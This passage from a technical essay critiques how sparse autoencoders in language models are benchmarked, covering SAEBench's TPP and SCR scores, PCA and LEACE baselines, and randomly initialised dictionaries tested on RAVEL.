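A more basic problem is that human concepts may not match the model's own. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) write that the scores depend on "subjective hypotheses about what SAEs should learn" and can overlook important latents. A model might have no single feature for "attorney" and instead combine features for courts, legal terms and formal biographies. An SAE that found exactly those features could score worse than one with a latent for the human label. More datasets would improve coverage but wouldn't solve this problem if people chose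 all the labels.

The concepts are also easier than average because the method requires probes that work. For example, the researchers didn't run TPP or SCR on Pythia-70M with the Amazon reviews, because probes on that model were poor at identifying product categories. That was sensible, since ablation can't damage a probe that already fails, but it limits both scores to concepts that a linear classifier can identify well.

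The scores could still support a comparison between SAEs when the tested concepts are not representative, as long as the SAEs' faults are general. Feature splitting and absorption come from the training objective, which applies to every concept, so an SAE that spreads professions over many latents will probably spread other concepts too. This argument is plausible for large differences, such as the one between Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs, and less so for small ones.

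The argument can also be tested, because if it holds, different datasets should rank SAEs similarly. SAEBench averages the scores from its two datasets, which hides any disagreement between them. In the Hugging Face run, TPP for one SAE fell as N increased on Bias in Bios but rose on the Amazon reviews. Classes from the same dataset share a style and a source, so the ten classes provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

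### What a score means without a baseline

A TPP score of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing what other methods would score with the same probes. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. For TPP and SCR, their baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They fitted it to 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. They plot PCA's TPP and SCR results but don't give the scores in the text.

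PCA reconstructs the activations perfectly, but nearly all its components are active on every token. This density should inflate TPP less for PCA than it could for a random SAE, because PCA measures each component from its mean, so zeroing a component sets it to its average value on general text. PCA is still an easy baseline to beat, because a direction with high variance need not correspond to any concept.

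A supervised eraser would provide the opposite reference point. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) uses labels to remove a concept so that no linear classifier, even a newly trained one, can achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess. It also changes the activations as little as possible. Karvonen and colleagues mention LEACE as earlier work but say they aim to measure SAEs, not to improve concept erasure.

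An idealised calculation suggests that LEACE could score about 0.44 on TPP. It assumes that the average activations of five equally common classes are all equally far apart, that the texts of each class are spread around their average by the same bell curve in every direction, and that each probe starts at an accuracy of 0.95. Erasing "nurse" gives every text the same output on the nurse probe, so that probe loses 0.45 in accuracy, while each of the others loses only about 0.012. Chanin's mean for the large Gemma Scope SAE at N = 20 was 0.045. LEACE would probably score lower on real classes, which overlap more, but running it would show how much of the SAE's shortfall is avoidable.

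LEACE would also avoid a weakness of SCR. In the earlier example with a bias of −5, a "nurse" latent worth 4 and a "female" latent worth 6, zeroing the "female" latent left every output below zero, so the score was 0 even though that latent had isolated gender perfectly. LEACE keeps the average activation unchanged, so on balanced data it would in effect replace the gender contribution with its mean of 3. Nurses would then get −5 + 4 + 3 = 2 and professors −5 + 3 = −2, so every classification would be correct and the score would be 1. A fair comparison should therefore also set the SAE's latents to their means.

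Random dictionaries test the opposite end of the scale. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One version kept its random decoder vectors throughout training, and another kept its random encoder. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder vector could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the RAVEL scores for BatchTopK SAEs:

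| Version | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more |
| Soft-frozen decoder | up to 0.78, at an L0 of 320 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 at an L0 of 160 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

The researchers conclude that causal editing can't distinguish learned representations from random ones. Only the soft-frozen version supports this conclusion, and that version is far from random. A vector held to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restriction leaves plenty of room for learning.

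The frozen decoder is a better control, and it scored clearly below the trained SAE. The difference is larger than it looks, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 if the reconstruction is accurate. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder achieved about a third to a half of the trained SAE's gain. Its less accurate reconstruction may have lowered its score, so this comparison could understate how well its edits work. Editing with random directions still works better than one might expect, perhaps because the learned mask can combine many of them.

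The study didn't apply these controls to TPP or SCR, which have no learned mask. If decoder vectors point in random directions, even the best aligned of the 73,728 in these SAEs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with a given probe's weight vector. If that weight vector has length 1, such a latent would need an activation of 40 to change the probe's output by 4, while a latent with a similarity of 0.8 would need only 5. A frozen decoder should therefore score poorly on TPP at small N, and a soft-frozen one might score well.
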